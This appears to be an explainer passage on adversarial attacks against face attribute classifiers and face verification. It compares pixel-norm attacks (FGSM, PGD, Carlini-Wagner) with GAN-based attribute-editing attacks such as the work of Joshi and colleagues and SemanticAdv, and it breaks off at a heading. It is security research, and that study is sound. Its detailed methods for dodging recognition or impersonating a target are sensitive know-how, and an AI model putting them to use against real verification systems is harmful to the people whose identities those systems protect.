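# Adversarial attacks that edit facial attributes through a conditional GAN, compared with pixel-norm attacks

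## What are a pixel-norm attack and a facial-attribute attack?

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition model deliberately changes a picture so that the model gives a wrong answer, although a person would still give the right one. On a photograph of a face, a pixel-norm attack adds noise that is usually too faint to notice, keeping its size under a fixed mathematical limit. A facial-attribute attack uses a generative network, a model that produces images, to redraw the face with some nameable property altered, such as by adding eyeglasses, making the skin paler or changing the hair colour. Added glasses are plainly visible, but few people find glasses suspicious. Many papers call attribute attacks "semantic" attacks because they alter what the picture depicts.

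### The models under attack

Much of this research attacks an attribute classifier, a network that takes one photograph and outputs a label such as female or male, young or old. These classifiers are usually trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), among others, sorted the photographs into female and male to train a gender classifier. The task is easy for a neural network. The gender classifier attacked in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) labeled 99.7% of its test photographs correctly before the attack, so almost any error under attack comes from the attack.

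Other work attacks face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes this one-to-one comparison from identification, which assigns one of many identities to a face. A verification system first finds and aligns the face in each photograph. A network then converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its distinguishing features. The network is trained so that embeddings of the same person lie close together. The system accepts the pair as the same person if the distance D between the two embeddings is at most some threshold τ.

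A generous threshold lets strangers through, and a strict one locks out the rightful owner. Engineers therefore usually fix the tolerable false positive rate (FPR) first and read the threshold off it:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of different-person pairs with } D\le\tau}{\text{number of different-person pairs}}$$

*FaceNet* (2015), the paper on an influential embedding network, calls the false positive rate (FPR) the false accept rate, and other papers call it the false match rate. For one of the networks attacked in *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), an FPR of one in a thousand corresponds to a distance threshold of 1.24, and an FPR of one in ten thousand to 0.60. Under the stricter setting, an attacker impersonating someone has to bring the embedding about twice as close to that person's, so a success rate for such an attack means little unless the FPR is also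 reported.

NIST (the US standards institute) and the FIDO industry alliance also require systems to wrongly accept at most one in ten thousand different-person pairs, or 0.01%, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models. At that setting, the best current systems wrongly reject under 1% of same-person pairs. The setting is awkward to test because even Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, has only 3,000 different-person pairs, of which a system at 0.01% should wrongly accept fewer than one.

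### Pixel noise and its limit

A photograph x is stored as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1 and has the correct label y. An adversarial example for a classifier f is an image x′ that a person would still label y but f labels as something else. A person can't check the label at every step of a computation, so pixel-norm attacks keep x′ so close to x that the correct label can hardly have changed.

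Closeness needs a measure. With δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, the common choice is an $l_p$ norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, it becomes the $l_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number. These two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.03 gives an $l_\infty$ norm of 0.03 and an $l_2$ norm of about 5.8, whereas changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both. The attacker picks a norm and a budget ε, and every perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is allowed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) conceded that no such norm matches human perception perfectly and declined to say which is best.

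The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss J, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. FGSM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss climbs, and FGSM moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

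$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

In a made-up example, a picture has three grey pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), and an age classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and outputs "young" when s is positive. Here s = 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the classifier correctly outputs "young". The gradient of the logistic loss at x is about (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40). The attack changes each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign, which gives (0.40, 0.50, 0.50). The new score is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the classifier outputs "old".

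In a linear classifier like this one, the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (here 0.1 × 6 = 0.6), and that sum grows with the number of pixels. If the 37,632 numbers in the small colour photograph had an average absolute weight of only 0.01, shifting the score by 0.6 would take an ε of about 0.0016, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, arguing that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to happen to them too. In a test on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

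In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. In the three-pixel example with α = 0.04, the third step would move each pixel 0.12 from its start, and the projection reduces that to 0.10. PGD gains nothing in this example because a linear model's gradient never changes sign, but it gains a lot on real networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured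 that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also based a defence on PGD, called adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels.

Carlini and Wagner turned the question around. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack fixes the damage, a chosen wrong label t, and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

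$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Z stands for the network's raw class scores, before it converts them into probabilities. The term g falls to zero once class t scores as high as every other class, and a positive κ makes the attack aim for a clear lead. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker writes the new picture as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises over w, which can take any value. The attack is much slower than FGSM, which computes a single gradient. In their experiments, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. To compare attacks at equal perturbation size, researchers also run versions of CW under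 an $l_\infty$ bound.

### Attributes and the network that redraws them

In this literature, an attribute is a visible property that people have a name for, such as black hair or a smile. The attribute vector a describes a face as a list of numbers, one per attribute. Some systems allow only 0 and 1, but Joshi and colleagues used real numbers. A positive value might mean facial hair and a zero or negative value none, with a continuous range from a faint moustache to a heavy one.

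A conditional generator is a network G(x, a) that takes a photograph x and an attribute vector a and returns the photograph redrawn to match the vector. It should return the original picture when the vector describes the face as it already is, and change only the corresponding attribute when one entry is changed. In practice, it does neither perfectly. Attributes tend to occur together in the training photographs, so a network can easily learn to change two when the user asked for one.

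Most of these generators descend from the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a vector of random noise z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. Training pulls one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

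One step adjusts D to raise this value, which pushes D's output towards 1 on real photographs and towards 0 on generated images. The next step adjusts G to lower it by producing images that D scores as real. After many thousands of alternations, if training succeeds, the generated images closely resemble the training photographs. The word "adversarial" refers to this contest between D and G, not to attacks on classifiers.

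A plain GAN generates a face from random noise, so the user cannot choose which face it produces. The auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) adds a label to the generator's input and a second classifier that penalises images that do not fit the label. Face editors also take an existing photograph as input. AttGAN, for example, penalises outputs that lack the requested attribute, as well as outputs that differ from the original when nothing should change. The related Fader Networks apply their discriminator to an internal code of the face.

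### The same problem with two different unknowns

With these pieces in place, the two attacks differ in one respect only, namely what the attacker may vary. A pixel-norm attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ J\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,$$

and an attribute attack solves

$$\max_{a}\ J\big(f(G(x,a)),y\big).$$

For the small colour photograph, δ has 37,632 entries, all of which must stay small. In the face experiments of Joshi and colleagues, the vector a had between one and six adjustable entries, and a small change to one of them can change a third of the picture. The attribute problem has no ε. Instead, every candidate must be an image that the generator G can produce, and the attacker relies on G to produce only plausible versions of the same face.

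An attribute edit is less certain than small pixel noise to leave the correct answer unchanged. Noise below a small ε almost never changes what a photograph shows, whereas an attribute edit changes it by design. If an attacker ages a face and an age classifier then answers "old", the classifier is right. The attacker must therefore edit only attributes that don't affect the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues attacked a gender classifier by editing eyeglasses, apparent age and skin tone, among other attributes. For face verification, Qiu and colleagues kept to 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours, that they assumed would preserve identity. Human viewers have to judge whether an edited face still passes as the same person.

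The loss is different for a verification model. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to accept the altered photograph as a specific other person, and so moves its embedding towards that person's until the distance drops below τ. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, the attacker wants to avoid being recognised, and so moves the photograph's embedding away from the attacker's own until the distance exceeds τ. Dodging is generally easier because the embedding can move in any direction away from the true identity.

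All the formulas so far assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box setting, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. The attacker usually makes the adversarial image on another model they control and hopes that it also works on the target. When it does, the attack is said to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial image.

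Papers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attacked images that produce the error the attacker wanted, or as robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly. If a classifier labels 500 photographs correctly and only 5 of them are still labeled correctly after an attack, robust accuracy is 1% and the success rate is 99%. The two figures add up to 100% only when any wrong label counts as a success. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label out of ten classes, an image can be misclassified and still count as a failed attack. This can't happen with a two-label gender classifier, because each image has only one possible wrong label.

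### How the idea arose

The first attacks in this field to change faces visibly used eyeglass frames. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues presented frames printed with a pattern they had computed against a face-recognition network. Three of the researchers wore them and dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonation was less consistent: one man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of attempts, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. The researchers wanted bystanders not to notice the attack, or to take it for an odd taste in glasses. Their follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), used a generative network to produce the frames. In both papers, the pattern on the frames fools the recognition network, whereas an attribute attack draws ordinary-looking glasses and may also slightly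 alter the rest of the face.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, allowed changes of any size, as long as a person still saw the same object. Since people recognise things by shape more than by colour, they kept each pixel's brightness and shifted the whole image's hue by one number and its saturation by another. Up to 1,000 random tries per image cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard image classifier, from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The first try succeeded on more than 14% of the images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on human participants, lists this as the first colour-based attack without a norm limit. The attack's lasting contribution to attribute attacks is the smaller search, over two numbers with a visible meaning instead of thousands of pixel values. But colour shifts are crude,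 and people can easily tell that a green face has been altered.

Generative models offered a more natural set of changes. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier and human judgement disagree. Pixel-norm examples are then a special case. To find the others, the team trained an AC-GAN and searched its noise input z, starting from a random point z⁰, for an image of class $y_s$ that the target classifier f would assign to another class $y_t$. With G(z, y) for the AC-GAN's generator and C for its auxiliary classifier, they minimised

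$$-\log f\big(y_t\mid G(z,y_s)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,0\big)-\lambda_2\log C\big(y_s\mid G(z,y_s)\big)$$

The first term rewards the wrong answer from f. The middle term keeps z near its random starting point so that repeated runs don't all produce the same image. Here ε limits changes to the noise vector, not to the pixels. The last term rewards images that the GAN's own classifier still assigns to the intended class. Because there is no original photograph to confirm the label, five crowd workers labelled each image, and an attack counted only if the majority chose the intended class. On two digit datasets and CelebA gender classification, the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time against adversarially trained classifiers.

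This search produces a new face that belongs to no real person. Song and colleagues could show that a gender classifier fails on some realistic picture of a woman, but they could not take a particular woman's photograph and find the change that defeats the classifier. In 2019, Joshi and colleagues, and independently Qiu and colleagues, made this possible by editing a given photograph with a conditional generator.

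## How does an attack find the attribute values that fool a classifier?

Joshi and colleagues start with a photograph, a classifier whose gradients they can compute, and a trained conditional generator. They pass the photograph through the generator, give the resulting face to the classifier, and adjust the attribute values in small steps to reduce the margin by which the correct class outscores the others. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The search is ordinary gradient descent on a handful of numbers, so most of the difficulty lies in getting a generator in which each number controls the attribute it is named for.

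A generator that changes a second attribute along with the requested one can make the attack meaningless. He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) tested an older editor in *AttGAN*. When they used it to make the hair of three example men blond, it turned all three into women, because most blond people in its training photographs were women. A gender classifier that switched from "male" to "female" on one of those pictures would be correct, so the attack would not have fooled it.

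### How a Fader Network separates attributes from the rest of the face

Pairs of photographs that show the same person and differ only in whether they wear glasses are rare. CelebA offers unpaired photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. In *Fader Networks*, Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) therefore trained their network to reconstruct photographs instead of learning from such pairs. An encoder compresses a colour photograph x of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) into a code z of 2,048 numbers. A decoder then rebuilds the photograph from z and the photograph's true attribute vector a.

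This task alone does not produce an editor. If z already records the glasses, the decoder can redraw them without using a, and changing a afterwards has no effect. Lample and colleagues solved this by removing the attribute information from z, which leaves a as the decoder's only source for it. They added a third network, the latent discriminator, which predicts the attributes from z alone. Training alternates between lowering the discriminator's loss and lowering the loss of the encoder and decoder:

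$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}=-\log P(a\mid z)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc,dec}}=\|G_{\text{dec}}(z,a)-x\|_2^2-\lambda\log P(1-a\mid z)$$

Here P is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a list of attribute labels, and 1 − a is the true list with every label reversed. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ makes the discriminator better at detecting glasses from the code. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc,dec}}$ brings the rebuilt picture closer to the original and makes the discriminator more likely to be wrong. If the encoder only swapped the signals for "glasses" and "no glasses", the discriminator would learn the swap after a few more training steps. To keep the discriminator from recovering, the encoder has to remove all information about glasses from the code.

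A large weight λ also removes other details and blurs the picture, while a small one leaves the attribute values with little influence. Lample and colleagues found it critical to start with λ = 0, so that the network first trained as a plain compressor, and to raise it slowly to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps. They discard the discriminator after training.

The decoder receives each attribute as a pair of numbers, [1, 0] for a face without glasses and [0, 1] for a face with them. It sees only those two pairs in training, but it accepts any numbers, and intermediate values produce intermediate faces. The attack depends on this because gradient descent changes the input in small steps. Changing the values doesn't always produce the intended attribute. After Lample and colleagues reversed the glasses attribute on test photographs, human judges identified the new value 76.6% of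 the time, against 97.6% for the glasses attribute in real photographs.

### What AttGAN does differently

He and colleagues objected to stripping the code. Attributes such as age and gender affect the whole face, they argued, so a code without any trace of them has lost other information as well, and the decoder's pictures come out too smooth. AttGAN keeps the encoder and decoder but puts no restriction on z. It checks the finished picture instead, with a weighted sum of three losses:

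$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc,dec}}=100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the absolute pixel difference between a photograph and the decoder's reconstruction of it using the photograph's own attributes. The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ grows when an attribute classifier trained only on real photographs does not detect the requested attributes in an edited face. The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a GAN discriminator and penalises images that look artificial. None of these losses directly compares an edited face with the original. He et al. rely on what the decoder learns from reconstruction carrying over to edited faces, since the same weights do both jobs.

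In an ablation, He and colleagues removed one loss at a time. Without the classification loss, the network returned the photograph unedited. Without the reconstruction loss, it drew the right attributes on what looked like a different person. Without the adversarial loss, it returned roughly the original photograph plus some noise, even though it was still trained to satisfy the attribute classifier. They suggested that the network had started to produce adversarial examples, with noise that made the classifier detect attributes no one could see. If so, a generator whose edits are judged only by a classifier can end up performing something like a pixel-norm attack on it, and the adversarial loss makes attributes such as glasses visible by requiring the edited image to look realistic.

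A single AttGAN model can edit 13 attributes, including eyeglasses, pale skin, moustache and several hair colours, and is fairly good at changing one without changing the others. He et al. used it to add moustaches to women's faces, a combination rarely or never present in its training photographs. The rest of each face still looked female, whereas two other editing models made the women look like men.

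### The search, step by step

The attacker sets the attribute vector a to a starting value and then repeats one round of computation:

1. Encode the attributes. An encoding function E converts a into the form that the generator expects. For a Fader Network, E replaces each value a by the pair (1 − a, a).
2. Generate the face x′ = G(x, E(a)).
3. Run the classifier f on x′ to get a score for each class.
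4. Compute the loss, which measures how far the correct class still leads.
5. Send the gradient of the loss back through the classifier, the frozen generator and E, and update a alone.
6. Generate the face again with the new a and classify it. If its label differs from that of the original photograph, return the face and stop. Otherwise start the next round, up to a fixed maximum.

The loss in step 4 is a modified Carlini-Wagner loss. With y for the correct label and $f(x')_t$ for the score of class t, it is

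$$\ell(x')=\max\Big(0,\ f(x')_y-\max_{t\ne y}f(x')_t\Big)$$

For a gender classifier, this loss is the correct score minus the wrong one, with negative values set to zero. Joshi and colleagues printed the formula with the subtraction reversed. That must be a slip, because the printed version is already zero for every face the classifier gets right, and their loop stops when the loss reaches zero. Subtracting the wrong score from the correct one also matches Carlini and Wagner's formula when the target is the only other class.

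Joshi and colleagues dropped the Carlini-Wagner term that favours small changes, so their loss doesn't favour a light pair of glasses over a heavy one. Only the limits on *a* and the rule of stopping at the first flipped label restrain the edit. Because the attack stops there, the final face usually lies just past the classifier's decision boundary, without the safety margin that a positive κ would add.

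In step 5, the chain rule combines what the classifier is sensitive to with what the generator can do. For a single attribute value a and a face of n pixel values,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_j}\,\frac{\partial x'_j}{\partial a}$$

The factor $\partial\ell/\partial x'_j$ comes from the classifier and is the kind of pixel gradient FGSM uses. The factor $\partial x'_j/\partial a$ comes from the generator and measures how pixel j changes as the glasses become more pronounced. A classifier may be extremely sensitive to a noise pattern on the forehead, but that sensitivity adds nothing to the sum if no eyeglasses value produces that pattern. With one attribute, the attacker can only reach faces on a single curve through a space of 196,608 dimensions, and the search moves back and forth along that curve.

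Joshi and colleagues describe the generator as a projection onto the set of plausible edits. In PGD, the projection moves a picture back when a step takes it outside the allowed set. The generator doesn't have to do this, because the attacker changes only its input.

That input still needs limits, and Joshi and colleagues built them into the encoding function. For Fader Networks, they kept each attribute value between −3 and 3. At the upper limit, the decoder receives the pair (−2, 3), which is far outside the two pairs it received in training. The limits don't guarantee that it still produces a believable face there. For AttGAN, they treated the vector as a change to the photograph's original attributes and kept its entries between −1 and 1. They also masked every attribute they did not want to edit. The mask is essential in an attack on a gender classifier because gender is one of AttGAN's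 13 attributes, and the quickest way to change the classifier's output would be to change the person's apparent gender.

How the encoding function enforces a limit can affect the search. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that if the objective simply clips pixel values, small changes to a value that has passed its limit have no effect on the picture. The gradient is then zero, so gradient descent can't detect that a smaller value would work better. The same would happen to an eyeglasses value that went above 3 under simple clipping.

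### One update in invented numbers

For the update, Joshi and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. They also tried plain stochastic gradient descent and another optimiser, RMSProp, and found that Adam succeeded most often and gave the sharpest pictures. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the method to work with little tuning. It keeps a running average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares, corrects both for having started at zero, and updates

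$$a_{\text{new}}=a-0.01\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient doubles, the numerator and denominator both double and the step stays the same.

The numbers in this example are invented. The photograph shows a woman without glasses, and the attacker may change only the eyeglasses value, which starts at a = 0. The encoding function turns that value into (1, 0), and the generator redraws the face almost unchanged. The classifier gives the face a score of 2.00 for "female" and 1.41 for "male", so the loss is 2.00 − 1.41 = 0.59.

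Suppose that raising a lowers the female score at a rate of 1.5 per unit and raises the male score at a rate of 0.9. The gradient of the loss is then −1.5 − 0.9 = −2.4. In the first round the corrected averages are just the gradient and its square, −2.4 and 5.76, so the step is

$$a_{\text{new}}=0-0.01\times\frac{-2.4}{\sqrt{5.76}}=0.01$$

The encoding function now gives (0.99, 0.01), and the generator produces a face with very faint glasses. The classifier's scores for this face are about 1.985 and 1.419. The loss has fallen to 0.566, but the label is still "female", so the search continues.

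| Updates so far | Eyeglasses value a | Female score | Male score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.000 | 1.410 | female |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.985 | 1.419 | female |
| 24 | 0.24 | 1.640 | 1.626 | female |
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.625 | 1.635 | male |

If the two rates stay constant, as the table assumes, the label flips after 25 updates, a quarter of the way to full glasses. In a real network the rates change as the frames take shape, and the loss can start to rise again. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would have moved the attribute value a by 0.024 in the first update, and by only 0.00024 if the gradient had been a hundred times smaller. Adam would have moved it by 0.01 in both cases, but at that step size, going from 0 to the limit of 3 takes roughly 300 updates even when every gradient points in the same direction.

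### One attribute, several attributes and the cascade

Joshi and colleagues built three versions of the attack on Fader Networks. In the single-attribute attack, the generator has one slider, such as eyeglasses or age, and the search adjusts one number, as in the example. In the multi-attribute attack, the generator has several sliders, such as eyeglasses, chubbiness and pale skin, and the search updates all of them in each round.

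Multi-attribute Fader Networks were hard to train. Lample and colleagues had presented easy scaling to several attributes as a strength of their design, and showed one network that changed gender, eye opening and glasses at once. But He and colleagues found that images became blurry with several attributes, and used a separate Fader Network for each attribute in their comparisons. Joshi and colleagues needed deeper and wider networks, which were also very prone to mode collapse, where a generator produces nearly the same output for many different inputs. They suspected that the difficulty came from the attributes themselves. Age, for example, correlates with skin texture and face shape in real photographs, and the encoder has to remove every trace of several such attributes from one code.

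They built the cascade to avoid this problem. It chains together single-attribute networks, each of which has to separate only its own attribute from the rest of the face:

$$x'=G_3\big(G_2(G_1(x,a_1),a_2),a_3\big)$$

If $G_1$ controls eyeglasses, $G_2$ age and $G_3$ nose shape, then $G_2$ ages a face that already has its new glasses. The search still treats $(a_1,a_2,a_3)$ as one vector and updates all three values in every round, and the gradient for $a_1$ passes back through all three generators. The cascade needs no new training, but image quality drops because each network compresses the face to a short code and rebuilds it. Detail lost at one stage is missing from the next, and the errors add up. Joshi and colleagues found that the cascade produced less sharp pictures than the other two versions and fooled the gender classifier less often than a single network with three sliders.

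The AttGAN version uses one pretrained network that can edit all 13 attributes, so it needs no cascade. Joshi and colleagues let the search adjust either five of them (eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache and hair colour) or those five plus eyebrows. The images were sharper than those from the Fader Networks.

### Gradient search against random guessing

Joshi and colleagues compared the gradient search with a simpler attack that, without using gradients, draws ten random attribute vectors for each photograph and keeps the one that most misleads the classifier. The gradient search lowered their gender classifier's accuracy more with every Fader Network they tried. With a single eyeglasses slider, for example, the classifier labelled 89% of the faces correctly after the random draws and 52% after the gradient search.

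The random draws also help with a weakness in the attack's test for success. Step 6 compares the label of a generated face with the label of the original photograph, so a flip counts even if the generator's blur caused it and the glasses had no effect. Random edits pass through the same generators and are blurred in the same way. For the three single-slider networks, accuracy after random draws never fell below 89%, so blur can explain only a small part of the attack's effect. Blur could explain more of the effect for the cascade of eyeglasses, age and nose shape, where random draws alone lowered accuracy to 55.6%.

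With AttGAN and five adjustable attributes, the result reversed. Random draws cut the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, while the gradient search left it at 70.4%. With six attributes, the two methods were about even. In the five-attribute case, the gradient search missed many values that fooled the classifier, probably because it follows one path in small steps from a single starting point, whereas ten random draws are spread across the permitted range. Pixel-norm attackers often deal with this problem by running PGD from several random starting points. Doing the same here would take little extra computation, since there are only five or six numbers to search.

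## How do attacks change a generator's internal features instead of its attribute inputs?

A conditional generator computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers between the attribute vector and the finished picture. An attacker with a copy of the generator can change those numbers directly. Qiu and colleagues did this in SemanticAdv, which gives the search far more to adjust than the handful of attribute values that Joshi and colleagues used. The drawback is that most of the intermediate numbers have no obvious meaning, unlike an attribute value such as eyeglasses. Later attacks on face verification have much the same tradeoff inside other generators, mainly StyleGAN and diffusion models.

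### How StarGAN edits a face

SemanticAdv edits faces with StarGAN. Many earlier editors could each translate between only two kinds of picture, such as black-haired and blond faces, so covering four kinds took twelve generators. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a single generator G(x, a). The generator copies the attribute vector a to every pixel position, so each pixel enters the network as three colour values followed by all the attribute values.

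In training, StarGAN edits each photograph towards a randomly chosen attribute vector $a^{\text{new}}$. Like AttGAN, it has one loss for results that look artificial and one for results without the requested attributes. A third loss makes the generator undo its own edit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\|x-G(G(x,a^{\text{new}}),a)\|_1$$

If the generator turned black hair blond and also reshaped the nose, it would have trouble restoring the original nose when changing the hair back to black, and the loss would rise. Choi and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the other two. AttGAN does not check its edited faces this way.

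The generator's first two layers shrink the picture to a quarter of its width and height, six blocks of layers process it, and two more layers enlarge it again. Each layer outputs a feature map, a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. For the 112 × 112 photographs that Qiu and colleagues used, the feature map in the middle has 28 × 28 positions with 256 numbers each, or 200,704 numbers in total. Choi and colleagues suspected that this spatial layout was why StarGAN preserved people's identities better than an older editor that compressed each face into a short vector.

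### Mixing two versions of the same face

SemanticAdv starts by choosing one attribute, for example blond hair, and reversing its entry in the attribute vector. It runs the first part of StarGAN, the encoder $G_{\text{enc}}$, twice on the same photograph, once with the original attributes a and once with the new ones. This yields one feature map for the face as it is and another for the same face with blond hair. The attack mixes the two and passes the result to the rest of the network, the decoder $G_{\text{dec}}$:

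$$f^*=\beta\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,a)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,a^{\text{new}}),\qquad x^*=G_{\text{dec}}(f^*)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that two arrays are multiplied element by element, so β is an array of 200,704 weights between 0 and 1, one for each feature value. A weight of 1 takes that value from the original face, and a weight of 0 takes it from the edited one.

Suppose that two of the feature values are 0.8 and −0.5 for the original face, and 0.2 and 1.5 for the blond version. With weights of 0.25 and 0.9, the mixed values are

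$$0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.2=0.35,\qquad 0.9\times(-0.5)+0.1\times1.5=-0.30$$

If both features shared one weight, getting 0.35 for the first would require a weight of 0.25, which would make the second 1.0. A shared weight can reach only points on the line between the two faces, while separate weights can reach any point in the rectangle with the two faces at opposite corners. With 200,704 features, that rectangle becomes a box with 200,704 dimensions. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, mixing features almost always fooled a verification model, while mixing the two attribute vectors with a single weight almost never did.

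The attack can change only features that the hair edit also changes, because where the two versions have the same feature value, every weight gives that same value. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues saw changes concentrated in regions related to the chosen attribute, while the noise from a Carlini-Wagner attack spread evenly over the image.

### What the search minimises

To impersonate a target person, the search lowers the distance Φ between the embedding of the mixed face and the embedding of the target's photograph. The loss is

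$$\mathcal{L}(x^*)=\max\{\kappa,\ \Phi(x^*,x^{\text{tgt}})\}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\beta)$$

Here κ is the verification threshold at a chosen false positive rate (FPR), whereas in the Carlini-Wagner attack it is a safety margin. For example, κ is 1.24 for an FPR of one in a thousand on one of the models. At a distance of 1.40, the first term is 1.40 and its gradient moves the face closer to the target. At 1.10, the term stays at 1.24 and its gradient is zero, so only the smoothness penalty affects β. An attacker who expects a stricter system can set a lower κ. In their strictest setting, Qiu and colleagues used 0.30, half the threshold for an FPR of one in ten thousand.

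The smoothness penalty discourages neighbouring weights from differing. It adds up the squared differences between each position in the grid and the positions below it and to its right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\beta)=\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2+\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2$$

Summing the squared differences between neighbouring weights gives the row 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 a penalty of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, and the row 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 a penalty of only 0.36. Qiu and colleagues wrote that the penalty favours patches of constant weight, but a gradual slope between the same values has a lower penalty still, since 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 gives 0.12. The penalty suppresses the speckled patterns that would let β imitate pixel noise. The search uses Adam for up to 500 steps, or up to 200 larger ones in the strictest setting, and is repeated for each of the 17 attributes.

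### Correcting the generator's own errors

StarGAN doesn't return a photograph exactly, even when the attributes stay the same. Left alone, this error would alter every attacked face, and some of the attack's success might come from bad copying. SemanticAdv therefore looks for a slightly different input x′ that makes the generator's output match the photograph:

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'}\|G(x',a)-x\|$$

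If the generator tended to darken faces a little, x′ would be a little brighter than x. The attack then computes its feature map from x′ instead of x.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the intermediate images at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The face reconstructed without any edit passed as the target person in at most 0.23% of cases. The fully edited face, with its new hair colour or expression but no mixing of features, passed in at most 0.31%, even for the most successful of the 17 attributes. So neither reconstruction errors nor the attribute edit alone can explain the attack's success. It comes from the pattern of weights that sets how much of the edited version to use for each feature, and this pattern doesn't correspond to any facial attribute we have a word for.

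### Ranking the attributes first

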